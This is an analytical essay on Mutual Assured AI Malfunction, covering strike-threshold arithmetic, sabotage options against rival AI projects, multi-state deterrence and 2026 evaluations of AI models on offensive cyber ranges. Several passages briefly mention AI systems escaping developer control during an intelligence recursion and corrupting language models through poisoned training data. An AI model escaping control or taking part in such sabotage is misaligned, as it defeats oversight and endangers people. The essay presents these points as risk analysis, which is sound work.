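# Deterrence and mistaken sabotage in an AI race among several cyber-capable states

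## Deterring an AI race by threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed standoff among states that compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Each state watches its rivals' AI projects and stands ready to sabotage any that get too far ahead. The argument is that if every state expects this, none will make a bid for dominance. The idea was proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI.

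MAIM is a theory of deterrence, which means preventing an act by making others expect to lose more from it than they gain. Most people who have analysed it assume two states, the United States and China. Other governments can also break into foreign networks, and they do not all accept the same risks, so a standoff among several states may unfold quite differently from one between two. The two-state case is still the place to start because it is simpler and the basic reasoning is the same.

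### Why a state might fear a rival's superintelligence

One fear is that the leading state in an AI race will dominate the others. AI systems that can do AI research could design better successors, which would design better ones in turn. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to today's AI-assisted research. A lead of a few months could grow until no rival can close it. The leading state would then hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no rival could effectively resist it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, collect the military versions of this worry. A superintelligent system might eliminate an enemy's nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or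 by designing a missile defence that lets nothing through.

The other fear is that the developer loses control of what it builds, a danger that promises of peaceful intent do not reduce. During a recursion, AI systems would have wide latitude to design their successors, with very little human supervision. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to alarm even the developer's allies, since a system that escaped control would threaten them too.

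Many analysts doubt that superintelligence would let a state dominate its rivals. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent attacker. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that progress may stay gradual and that a state that has fallen behind could steal the leader's model. A reply posted beneath their article partly agrees, saying that the danger to a state depends on the gap between its AI and its rival's, whatever the absolute level. But if AI research speeds up, a short gap in time can become a large gap in capability.

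Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a government may attack to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage even if such an advantage is technically impossible. Few governments currently appear frightened enough to do so. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds that officials in both the United States and China see the competition as a long one and do not foresee a sudden threshold. MAIM is therefore mostly a forecast of what governments will do once they are more convinced that a rival could gain a decisive advantage.

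### The ladder of sabotage

Sabotage here means deliberately slowing, corrupting or disabling a rival's AI project, by cyber or physical means. The methods Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described range from covertly degrading a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model, to destroying data centres with missiles or bombs. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a fuller list, in order of severity: unattributed physical damage such as cut fibre-optic cables, the killing of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, and nuclear weapons, including a detonation high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across a continent. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before it. Escalation means moving to a more severe step, or provoking the other side to do so.

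States have already used some of these methods against weapons programmes. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier AI an easier target because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Mazarr, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, disagrees about the upper steps. He argues that there are hundreds of AI-related targets spread over a whole country, so neither the United States nor China could hit them all without nuclear weapons.

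A state that threatens sabotage also has to convey its red lines, the stated or implied limits beyond which another state should expect a response. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose the intelligence recursion as the main red line.

Wildeford and Delaney object that the proposal mixes a prediction that states will behave this way with a recommendation that they should. The reply beneath their article concedes that the paper could have been clearer and says the proposal is both. It argues that states can already spy on and cripple large AI projects and have reason to do so, and that they should keep their own projects open to such attack because a project that nobody can see or stop would frighten rivals more.

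### When a state would strike

Whether a government would carry out such an attack depends on what it expects to lose by waiting. Four quantities are enough for a simple rule:

- p, the chance that the rival gains a decisive strategic advantage if nobody interferes
- L, the loss that this would bring
- s, the chance that sabotage works
- C, the expected cost of the sabotage, retaliation included

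A state that waits expects to lose p × L. A state that strikes pays C, and with probability 1 − s the attack fails and the original danger remains, so it expects to lose C + (1 − s) × p × L. Striking is the better choice when the second sum is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

s × p × L > C.

Dividing both sides by s × L gives the strike threshold, C/(sL). This is the minimum probability a state must assign to the rival's project gaining a decisive advantage before it sabotages that project.

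Suppose C = 20, L = 100 and s = 0.5, so the threshold is 20/(0.5 × 100) = 0.4. A government that puts p at 0.3 loses 30 on average by waiting and 35 by attacking (20 for the attack, plus half of the 30 it would lose by waiting), so it waits. At p = 0.5 it loses 50 by waiting and 45 by attacking, so it attacks.

The leading state can raise that threshold by threatening to retaliate or by hardening its data centres. If the threat of retaliation doubles C to 40, the threshold doubles to 0.8, and once C passes 50 no estimate of p justifies an attack. If hardening cuts s from 0.5 to 0.25, the threshold also rises to 0.8. Wildeford and Delaney describe combining the two as a real alternative for Washington, risky but not obviously riskier than living under the threat of sabotage. They note that in 2018 the US government left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The American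 position on AI in particular is less developed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of American AI systems, with commitments to specific responses, and treats the lack of one as a significant gap.

The rule assumes that a successful attack removes the danger permanently, but real sabotage mostly delays it; Delaney's own test of success is a six-month delay. An attack that only postpones the danger saves less than L, so the true threshold is higher. Timing, which the rule also omits, favours attacking earlier. Mazarr points out that a state which reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it could block the attack, so s may fall sharply just as p approaches certainty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, sets out the requirement in *Refining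 MAIM*: there must be some level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt, and interrupting it must forestall what comes after. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, express the same constraint in terms of speed, saying that rivals must notice and respond faster than the leader can secretly break out.

The rule also assumes that a government weighs losses by simple averages. But governments differ in risk tolerance, which is their willingness to accept a chance of heavy loss. Other things equal, a government with a higher risk tolerance has a lower threshold.

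### A threat needs an assurance

The strike rule describes the state that attacks, but deterrence depends on what the other government believes when it decides whether to race. That government has to believe that racing will bring sabotage, though it may suspect that the threat is a bluff. It also has to believe that holding back will keep it safe, so the threat must come with assurance, a promise not to attack a state that holds back.

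Deterrence depends as much on assuring states that they won't be attacked if they hold back as on threatening those that race. Suppose racing is worth 30 units more to a state than holding back, before counting any sabotage, and an attack would do 100 units of damage. If racing carries a 50% chance of attack and holding back carries none, racing adds 50 units of expected damage for a gain of 30, so the state holds back. Now suppose the state faces a 30% chance of attack even if it holds back, perhaps because its rivals are nervous or misread its intentions. Racing then adds only 20 units of expected damage, so the state races, even though the chance of being attacked for racing is still 50%.

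Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues, one of them Mazarr, raised a related difficulty early on. A state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or suffers sabotage, so it might as well race and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that races has to spend on hardening, which slows its research. If it also ignores mild sabotage and refuses to negotiate, it reveals its intentions to rivals and justifies stronger measures. They also think the threat can do good without stopping the race, by steering a determined state away from the most dangerous methods. These are fair points about the drawbacks of racing, but they hold only if rivals do escalate, and they offer little to a state wondering what it would gain by stopping.

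*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models an AI race without any assurance. It treats the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, yet in a single round both sides choose sabotage. Repeating the game often helps cooperation in such models, but here it makes matters worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that both sides share, such as misuse or AI that does not follow its makers' intentions. These results follow from the payoffs Root assigns, so they are a warning about races with this structure rather than a forecast.

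The leading state could itself promise not to use superintelligence to destroy other governments. Patell and Guest call this "restraint" and study how to make it believable. They see two obstacles. Penalties for breaking the promise, such as lost reputation or money, may look trivial to a state that has since gained overwhelming power. And the people who made the promise may be replaced, or may change their minds once dominance is within reach. Hendrycks and Khoja consider such promises nearly worthless and say that American assurances would not comfort Russia. Patell and Guest think this is too quick, because a rival only has to be confident enough in American goodwill not to attack, and it may already doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States is about to get one. The strike rule gives their argument some limited support. If a promise persuades the rival in the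 invented case that the expected loss L is 60 instead of 100, its threshold for striking rises from 0.4 to about 0.67.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The name MAIM is a play on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either superpower could answer a nuclear attack by destroying the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work and check whether MAIM meets each one.

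| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI projects and their sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A launch is unmistakable | Progress comes in small steps, and no single step marks the limit |
| Visibility | States see missiles coming in time to react | Developers may hide or disperse projects, and outsiders struggle to judge what a system can do |
| Attribution (working out who attacked) | The victim knows who fired | Advanced AI could imitate another state's methods |
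| Retaliation survives a first strike | Very likely | Unknown |
| Retaliation succeeds | Very likely | Sabotage may fail, and owners can rebuild or move the work |
| Weapons stay under control | Warheads do not launch themselves | AI systems might escape control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know all of the above | Governments do not yet operate on these principles |

They find the red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding missing, and leave the other three as open questions.

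Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by the standards of MAD. MAD is a threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM is a threat to act before a rival finishes a project, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. On this reading, states don't need forces that can survive a first strike, and the threat doesn't depend on attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back whoever carries it out. On shared understanding, they reply that norms follow strategic facts and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

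This answers the point about surviving a first strike but does less to answer the others. The strike rule still depends on s, the chance that an attack succeeds, and threatening an attack that will probably fail does not deter much. Attribution also affects C, because a victim who cannot identify the attacker cannot easily punish it. The lower risk of punishment makes sabotage more likely, which strengthens the threat but does not make the standoff calmer.

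The two sides disagree less about red lines than they seem to. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague line can deter, and cite the American power grid. US generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, nobody has said exactly where the limit lies, and no rival has taken the grid down. Delaney gives the similar example of Russia, which tests NATO airspace with jets and drones without knowing what would get them shot down. Everyone can see the acts in both examples, but a recursion could begin inside a rival's data centre without any outside government being sure of it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes that difficulty the central objection to MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, long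 enough for a rival to find out and act.

Mazarr has a deeper complaint, which is that MAIM turns the logic of MAD upside down. Nuclear peace rested on the fact that neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM makes the first strike the instrument of peace. A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the contrast exact. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the destruction that follows if it does not, and I a cost that the attacker pays either way. A first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

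(I + (1 − π) × D)/π.

With invented values of I = 10 and D = 1,000, the prize must be about 122 to justify a first strike that works nine times in ten, and 9,100 to justify one that works one time in ten. Weapons that survive attack push π towards zero and make the required prize impossibly large, so both sides can safely wait. The same paper assumes that a state which loses the AI race has no second strike, because the winner dominates it in every field. If that is right, waiting is dangerous because the loser can only use force before the race ends.

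AI deterrence could more closely resemble nuclear deterrence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a 2022 suggestion by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers might coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Such a threat would protect AI projects from the kind of sabotage that MAIM threatens, so a state that adopted both would be threatening to punish others for what it reserves the right to do itself.

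### One analyst's odds

Delaney has tried to quantify the argument, with the United States in the lead and China as the potential saboteur. He estimates a 70% chance, roughly, that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He doesn't go higher partly because even a superintelligent attacker would find it difficult to disable a whole nuclear arsenal, and partly because he doubts that the Chinese establishment will take such speculation seriously. If China does expect this, he estimates about a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. He thinks Chinese distrust of American intentions makes such attacks more likely, but fear of escalation makes them less likely. If both conditions hold, he estimates about a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three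 estimates gives a chance of roughly 25% that all three things happen.

The 25% figure is Delaney's personal judgement, not based on a survey or data set, and it is sensitive to its inputs. Raising each of the three numbers by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. His definitions are also slightly inconsistent. He reads the 25% as the chance that this dynamic slows AI development by six months or more, but if Chinese attacks have already cost the United States six months, that slowdown has happened however the United States responds. His own numbers put the chance of that at 42%. The 25% is better read as the chance that the whole sequence ends in an American retreat. A threat that worked so well that China never had to attack would also fail his test for the middle claim, even though deterrence would have fully succeeded.

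### Why two states?

The original proposal does not limit the standoff to two states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote of any state's bid for dominance and of sabotage by its "rivals". The focus on two states came from later commentary. Wildeford and Delaney explain in a footnote that they chose the United States and China to make the argument easier to follow. Root's games have two players, and MIRI describes the regime as one between the United States and China.

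Delaney notes that Russia could take China's place in his argument, and might have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, suggesting that a country like Russia, with a weak AI programme, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Each government makes its own estimate of every quantity in the strike rule, so Russia's threshold may differ from China's. To avoid attack, an American project that worries both governments has to stay below the lower threshold, and the United States knows neither threshold exactly.

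## Which states could sabotage an AI project, and at what risk

Many governments besides the American, Chinese and Russian ones employ hackers. The *Cyber Operations Tracker*, a database run by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists 34 countries as suspected sponsors of cyber operations since 2005. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea account for 77% of the suspected operations. The tracker's launch announcement, *CFR Tracker Documents Rise in States Sponsoring Cyberattacks*, counted only 16 countries, with Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Mexico among the newcomers. An early update, *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker*, added Lebanon and Ethiopia.

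These totals depend on what becomes public. The compilers add a country when somebody links an operation to it, so the total could rise even if no new state started hacking. The tracker's timeline stops at 2023, so 34 is not a count for 2026. The compilers acknowledge a bias towards victims in English-speaking countries, which probably inflates the share of the four states that most often attack those countries and leaves out some Western government operations elsewhere. *The Cyber Arms Watch*, a country-by-country survey, finds that relatively little is publicly known about states' offensive capabilities.

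Most of the recorded activity is also spying, including most of the 76 operations that the tracker lists for 2019. Other entries cover website defacement and leaks of stolen documents. Here, a cyber-capable state is one that can break into a well-defended foreign network and disrupt it. The list includes states that may be unable to do this and omits any that can but have never been caught.

### From breaking in to stopping a project

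A state that is spying on an AI project's network already has some of the access it needs to sabotage the project. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) examines 48 propositions about cyber conflict that three other scholars had collected. One is that attack is a "lesser included case" of espionage, since an intruder who can read files can often delete them too. Another is that cyber capabilities are short-lived and their effects are hard to predict. A government could therefore spend months inside an AI laboratory's network without knowing how much it could delay the laboratory's work.

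Deleting files may do little damage, because developers save copies of a model at intervals during training and may lose only the work since the last copy. Lasting damage requires breaking equipment that is slow to replace, or corrupting the model without anyone noticing. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes work on both methods by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories. Racks of AI processors that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, which makes cooling and power controls attractive targets. Corrupting a language model through its training data takes nearly the same number of poisoned samples however large the data set is, so producing them takes little effort, but the attacker still has to get them into the data. The researchers have not yet quantified any of these methods,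 and they leave data poisoning for later work.

Delaney suggests that China could claim to have planted malicious code in an American training run, whether or not it had. The ability to break in might be enough to make the claim plausible. If it were plausible, the United States might not trust its own model with military tasks, which is where much of a decisive advantage would come from.

### How AI may enlarge the group

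AI could increase the number of cyber-capable states by doing work that now takes skilled people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well models can do this work using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks on its own. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

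Progress since then has been quick. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published the following month, reports that a newer version of the same model completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Before those results, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. But both ranges were easy targets, because nobody defended the networks and the models started with access to them.

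A newer range, Zero Energy, is harder and more like an AI laboratory. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The model must gain administrative control of the research network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that AISI's chief executive had expected the range to go unsolved for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, a trivial sum for any government.

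The test still fell short of real conditions, partly because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network had automated protection but no human defenders, that one set of Windows security features was off, and that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

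Other considerations suggest that the results understate the danger. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks that bigger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve them. Haigh notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But the test ends when the model recovers an administrator's password data, and a saboteur would still have to damage the project after that.

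Few governments can build such models, and the companies that do can monitor users and refuse dangerous requests. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so a government can run one on its own machines and strip out the safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two recent open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the better of the two, GLM-5.2, matched models released four months earlier, and on the ranges it matched a model almost seven months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reaches a similar figure using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

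AISI considers its range comparison the weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overstated the lag. Both open-weight models matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier, and AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jumps that came afterwards.

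An AI model can complete a cyberattack test once long before it is reliable enough for a government to depend on. The developer of Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, released it in July 2026 and planned to publish the weights within days. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that the model finished The Last Ones, a 32-step test, in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did. On average it reached step 17, against 28.5 for the best American models. Given 41 known flaws in software that powers the Chrome browser, it never turned one into an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, whereas the leading models did so for 20 on average.

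The lag also helps the most likely targets. A frontier laboratory can defend itself with its own newest models, which should be several months ahead of anything a poorer state can download. Lohn gives nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concludes that there is no single answer to how AI will affect the balance. He also notes that governments rely on large teams and on networks that disguise where an attack comes from. A downloaded model does not supply those networks. AI will probably enable more states to break into ordinary companies before it enables more states to stop a frontier AI project.

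### Three reasons for a low threshold

A state becomes more willing to strike as its ability improves, because the strike threshold, C/(sL), falls as s, the chance that sabotage works, rises. An unskilled state with s = 0.1, C = 5 and L = 100 has a threshold of 0.5. If AI raises s to 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.1. A government that was always willing to take the risk but had little hope of success would then become one of the most likely to strike.

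Among states of equal skill, a low threshold can have three causes, and the first is little exposure to retaliation. Two hypothetical states both have s = 0.5 and L = 100. The first depends on banks, power grids and data centres that a victim could attack in return, so its C is 20 and its threshold is 0.4. The second has little for a victim to hit, so its C is 5 and its threshold is 0.1. If both put the chance that their rival gains a decisive advantage at 0.25, the first state waits and the second attacks.

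A large expected loss has the same effect. If the exposed state believed a rival's success would end its regime, and so set L at 400, its threshold would also be 20/(0.5 × 400) = 0.1.

Risk tolerance works differently, because it changes how a government weighs the losses. Suppose the exposed state's C of 20 consists of a 10% chance of a war that would bring a loss of 200. A risk-seeking leader who gives that war a quarter of its true weight acts as if C were 5, which again makes the threshold 0.1, while a cautious leader who gives it double weight acts as if C were 40, which raises the threshold to 0.8. This assumes that the leader fears war most. Waiting is also risky, and a cautious leader who feared foreign domination more than war might strike early.

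A rival that sees only that a state is ready to attack cannot easily tell which of the three causes explains it, and the same response may not suit them all. Threatening heavier retaliation does little against a state with few assets to hit. If the state is acting out of fear, the threat can add to that fear and offset its own deterrent effect. For example, if a threat doubled C from 20 to 40 but also convinced the frightened government that L was 800, the government's threshold would stay at 0.1.

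### Five positions in the race

These quantities vary with a state's position in the race. The five examples in the table, all with L = 100, are invented and only show how the same rule can produce very different thresholds.

| Position | s | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, facing a rival that is catching up | 0.8 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Close follower | 0.5 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Nuclear power lagging in AI | 0.5 | 15 | 0.3 |
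| Isolated state with few networks | 0.25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Middle power hosting foreign data centres | 0.2 | 40 | 2 (never strikes) |

The leader has the best AI to attack with, but it also has valuable data centres. Attacking a follower would invite attacks on the project that keeps the leader ahead.

A close follower has similar assets at risk, but it could also avoid defeat by keeping up. Delaney thinks China may expect to keep up, if necessary by stealing American models late in the race. That expectation lowers its estimate of the danger and gives it a high threshold for sabotage. But he adds that China has less computing power, so it might fall behind even with the same models.

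Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because a lagging nuclear power cannot protect itself by keeping up. A Kremlin-aligned university puts Russia as much as three to five years behind the United States and China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, and the country lacks advanced chips and has lost engineers. Russia therefore has less AI to lose in an exchange of sabotage, and its nuclear weapons make a large military reply dangerous. But those weapons may also make Russia harder to dominate. If Russian leaders trust them to survive a rival's superintelligence, L falls and the threshold rises.

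North Korea most closely resembles the isolated state. Lohn notes that because cyber conflict is cheap to enter, a small, less advanced country may be able to threaten an advanced country's many digital targets while having fewer of its own. Having fewer targets protects the small country only if the victim retaliates with cyberattacks. If North Korea's government expected bombs instead, and C rose from 5 to 25, its threshold would rise from 0.2 to 1. Better AI would lower the threshold by raising s. With C still at 5, doubling s to 0.5 would cut the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1.

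A middle power such as the United Arab Emirates could disrupt a foreign data centre on its soil without hacking, by cutting the power. This would rarely stop the project, because the owner has other sites at home. The host would also lose its investment and probably a protector. Such a state is more likely to suffer an attack than to launch one. Its role as host also complicates sabotage by other states, because bombing the data centre would mean attacking the host country as well as the foreign owner.

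### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Iran did this on 1 March 2026, early in its war that year, when its drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the attacks damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. In September Amazon concluded that it could not restore data that customers had stored at two of the sites and nowhere else. By then, most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

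About a month after the strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as possible targets in the Gulf. It then threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data centre, but Help Net Security notes that it never carried out the threat. The UAE is reportedly reviewing the project. The threat may have contributed to that decision, though the attacks in March had already given the UAE reason to review it.

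Russia and Ukraine have gone further and attacked each other's data centres. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out three belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes. People across Russia had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around cities. Days later Ukraine also hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building. Russia's nuclear weapons did not prevent these strikes. A nuclear power that lags in AI evidently has more networks to lose than its weak AI industry suggests, so the C of 15 in the table may be too low for Russia.

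These attacks show that governments will treat data centres as military targets, and that cheap drones can disable buildings too large to hide or move. The delay from such an attack depends on the victim. Amazon's customers could switch to other regions, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of processors working together, and it is hard to arrange that elsewhere at short notice. The Yandex sites housed supercomputers built on American chips that Russia cannot easily replace, while an American laboratory would have much better access to replacements.

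These attacks are much weaker evidence about sabotage in peacetime. C is the cost that an attack adds, which is small when the countries are already bombing each other. In peacetime, the same strike could start a war. Neither campaign was an attempt to stop superintelligence, either. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the Yandex strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race, and Iran's targets were commercial cloud services. We can therefore infer almost nothing from these attacks about how sure of a rival's coming dominance a government would have to be before it struck.

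A cyberattack leaves less evidence of who was responsible than a physical attack does, and this lowers the risk to the attacker. But it requires existing access to the network, which defenders may close off at any time. Its results are also harder to check. Satellite pictures can show whether a building burned, but a state that has tampered with a training run may not know for months whether it delayed the project at all.

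## What further states do to the deterrent threat

Each additional state capable of sabotage raises the chance that somebody will attack a government's AI project if it races, which seems to strengthen the deterrent threat. But deterrence also requires assurance that a government won't be attacked if it holds back, and every additional state must also leave that government alone.

Recent formal models leave out further states. Like Root's games, the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) has only two players, each of which chooses between racing and pausing. In this model, racing is the only stable outcome when the two are close in capability and fear each other's lead more than a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues concede that world politics has more than two powers, but they think two players are enough because so few states have the computing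 power and talent to build superintelligence. That is a good reason to expect few racers, but little reason to expect few saboteurs, who need a way into a project rather than the means to build one.

### How the chances combine

Let q be the chance that a particular state strikes. If states decide independently, the chance that none of them strikes is the product of all the (1 − q) terms. The chance that at least one strikes is therefore

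1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ).

A state considering whether to race should calculate this twice, once assuming it races and once assuming it holds back. The difference is the margin, or how much safer the state is if it holds back.

In an invented example, two states each independently have a 10% chance of attacking the leader if it races and a 1% chance if it holds back. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.9² = 19% if the leader races and 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, if it holds back, so racing raises the chance by 17 percentage points. A third state then gains the ability to sabotage the leader, and distrusts it so much that it has a 40% chance of attacking whatever the leader does. The chance of an attack rises to 51% if the leader races and 41% if it holds back, so racing now raises the chance by only 10 points.

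Suppose an attack does 100 units of damage and racing is worth 15 units more than holding back. Against the first two states, racing adds 17 units of expected damage, so the leader holds back. Once the third state arrives, racing adds only 10 units, so the leader races, even though it is now more likely than not to suffer an attack. In general, if a new state strikes with the same chance q whether or not the leader races, it multiplies the amount that racing adds to the chance of an attack by 1 − q, because holding back makes no difference when that state attacks. A second newcomer of the same kind would cut the added chance to 6 percentage points.

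Such states are plausible. Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf because of a war unrelated to superintelligence, and no restraint in AI research would have protected them. Fear can have the same effect as hostility. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes the problem facing a government that wants to stop a rival's nuclear weapons programme. It cannot wait for a successful test, because by then a failed attack could bring a nuclear reply, and it cannot be sure how close the rival is. It therefore has reason to act too early rather than too late, and if it acts early enough it can justify attacking even a peaceful energy programme, as the article says Israel did in Iraq. Ordinary AI research is similarly hard to distinguish from the early stages of a bid for dominance.

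A newcomer can also strengthen deterrence. If the third state had a 40% chance of striking a racing leader but only a 1% chance of striking a restrained one, the total chances of an attack would be 51% and 3%, a margin of 48 points. With the same 40% chance of striking a racing leader, the newcomer would widen the original margin as long as its chance of striking a restrained one stayed below about 33%. Just below that limit, a restrained leader would still face an attack about a third of the time and might well look for a way out of the standoff, but it would have slightly more reason than before not to race.

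The next table, also invented, shows what happens when every state resembles the first two and strikes with a chance of 10% or 1%.

| Potential saboteurs | Attack if the leader races | Attack if it holds back | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 2% | 17 |
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 36 |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 56 |
| 25 | 93% | 22% | 71 |
| 50 | 99% | 39% | 60 |

The margin peaks at about 25 states. Beyond that, an attack on a racer is already almost certain, but each new state still adds a small chance of an unprovoked attack. Few people expect 25 governments to be able to disrupt a frontier laboratory, so in practice how careful the new states are matters more than how many there are. Deterrence keeps improving as many careful states join, but a single reckless one can undo much of that improvement.

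Skill also matters, because the formula includes attacks that fail. Multiplying each q by s, the chance that sabotage succeeds, gives the chance that at least one state disrupts the project. A reckless state that strikes 40% of the time but succeeds once in ten attempts has an effective q of 4% and barely affects the margin. Better AI tools would raise that success rate and make such a state matter more. They would also help several mediocre attackers succeed where one would fail. If three states attack by independent routes and each has a one in four chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58%. A leader that closed one route would still face the other two, so hardening a project against several states takes more work than hardening it against one.

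All of this assumes that states decide independently. If several governments rely on the same intelligence, they may all strike or all wait. If two states each have a 10% chance of striking and always make the same choice, the chance that at least one strikes is 10%, instead of 19% if they decide independently. Even with identical information, each government's choice may depend on what it expects the others to do.

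### Leaving the attack to someone else

If one rival's sabotage stops the leader, every other rival is safer too, but only the saboteur risks retaliation. Each rival therefore has a reason to wait for another to act. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, after a 1985 article by the sociologist Andreas Diekmann. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) describes a group in which any member can make a small sacrifice to produce something that benefits everyone. In *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020), the members are people evacuating a building who pass someone injured. Anyone who helps gets the benefit minus the sacrifice, whatever the others do, while a bystander gets the whole benefit if somebody else helps and nothing if nobody does.

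For AI sabotage, let n be the number of rivals facing the leader, b the benefit to each rival of stopping the project, and c the cost to the one that does it, with c smaller than b. Assume for now that a single attack always works. A state that strikes gets b − c for certain. A state that waits gets b unless all n − 1 of the others wait as well. If each of them strikes with chance q, it expects

b × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹].

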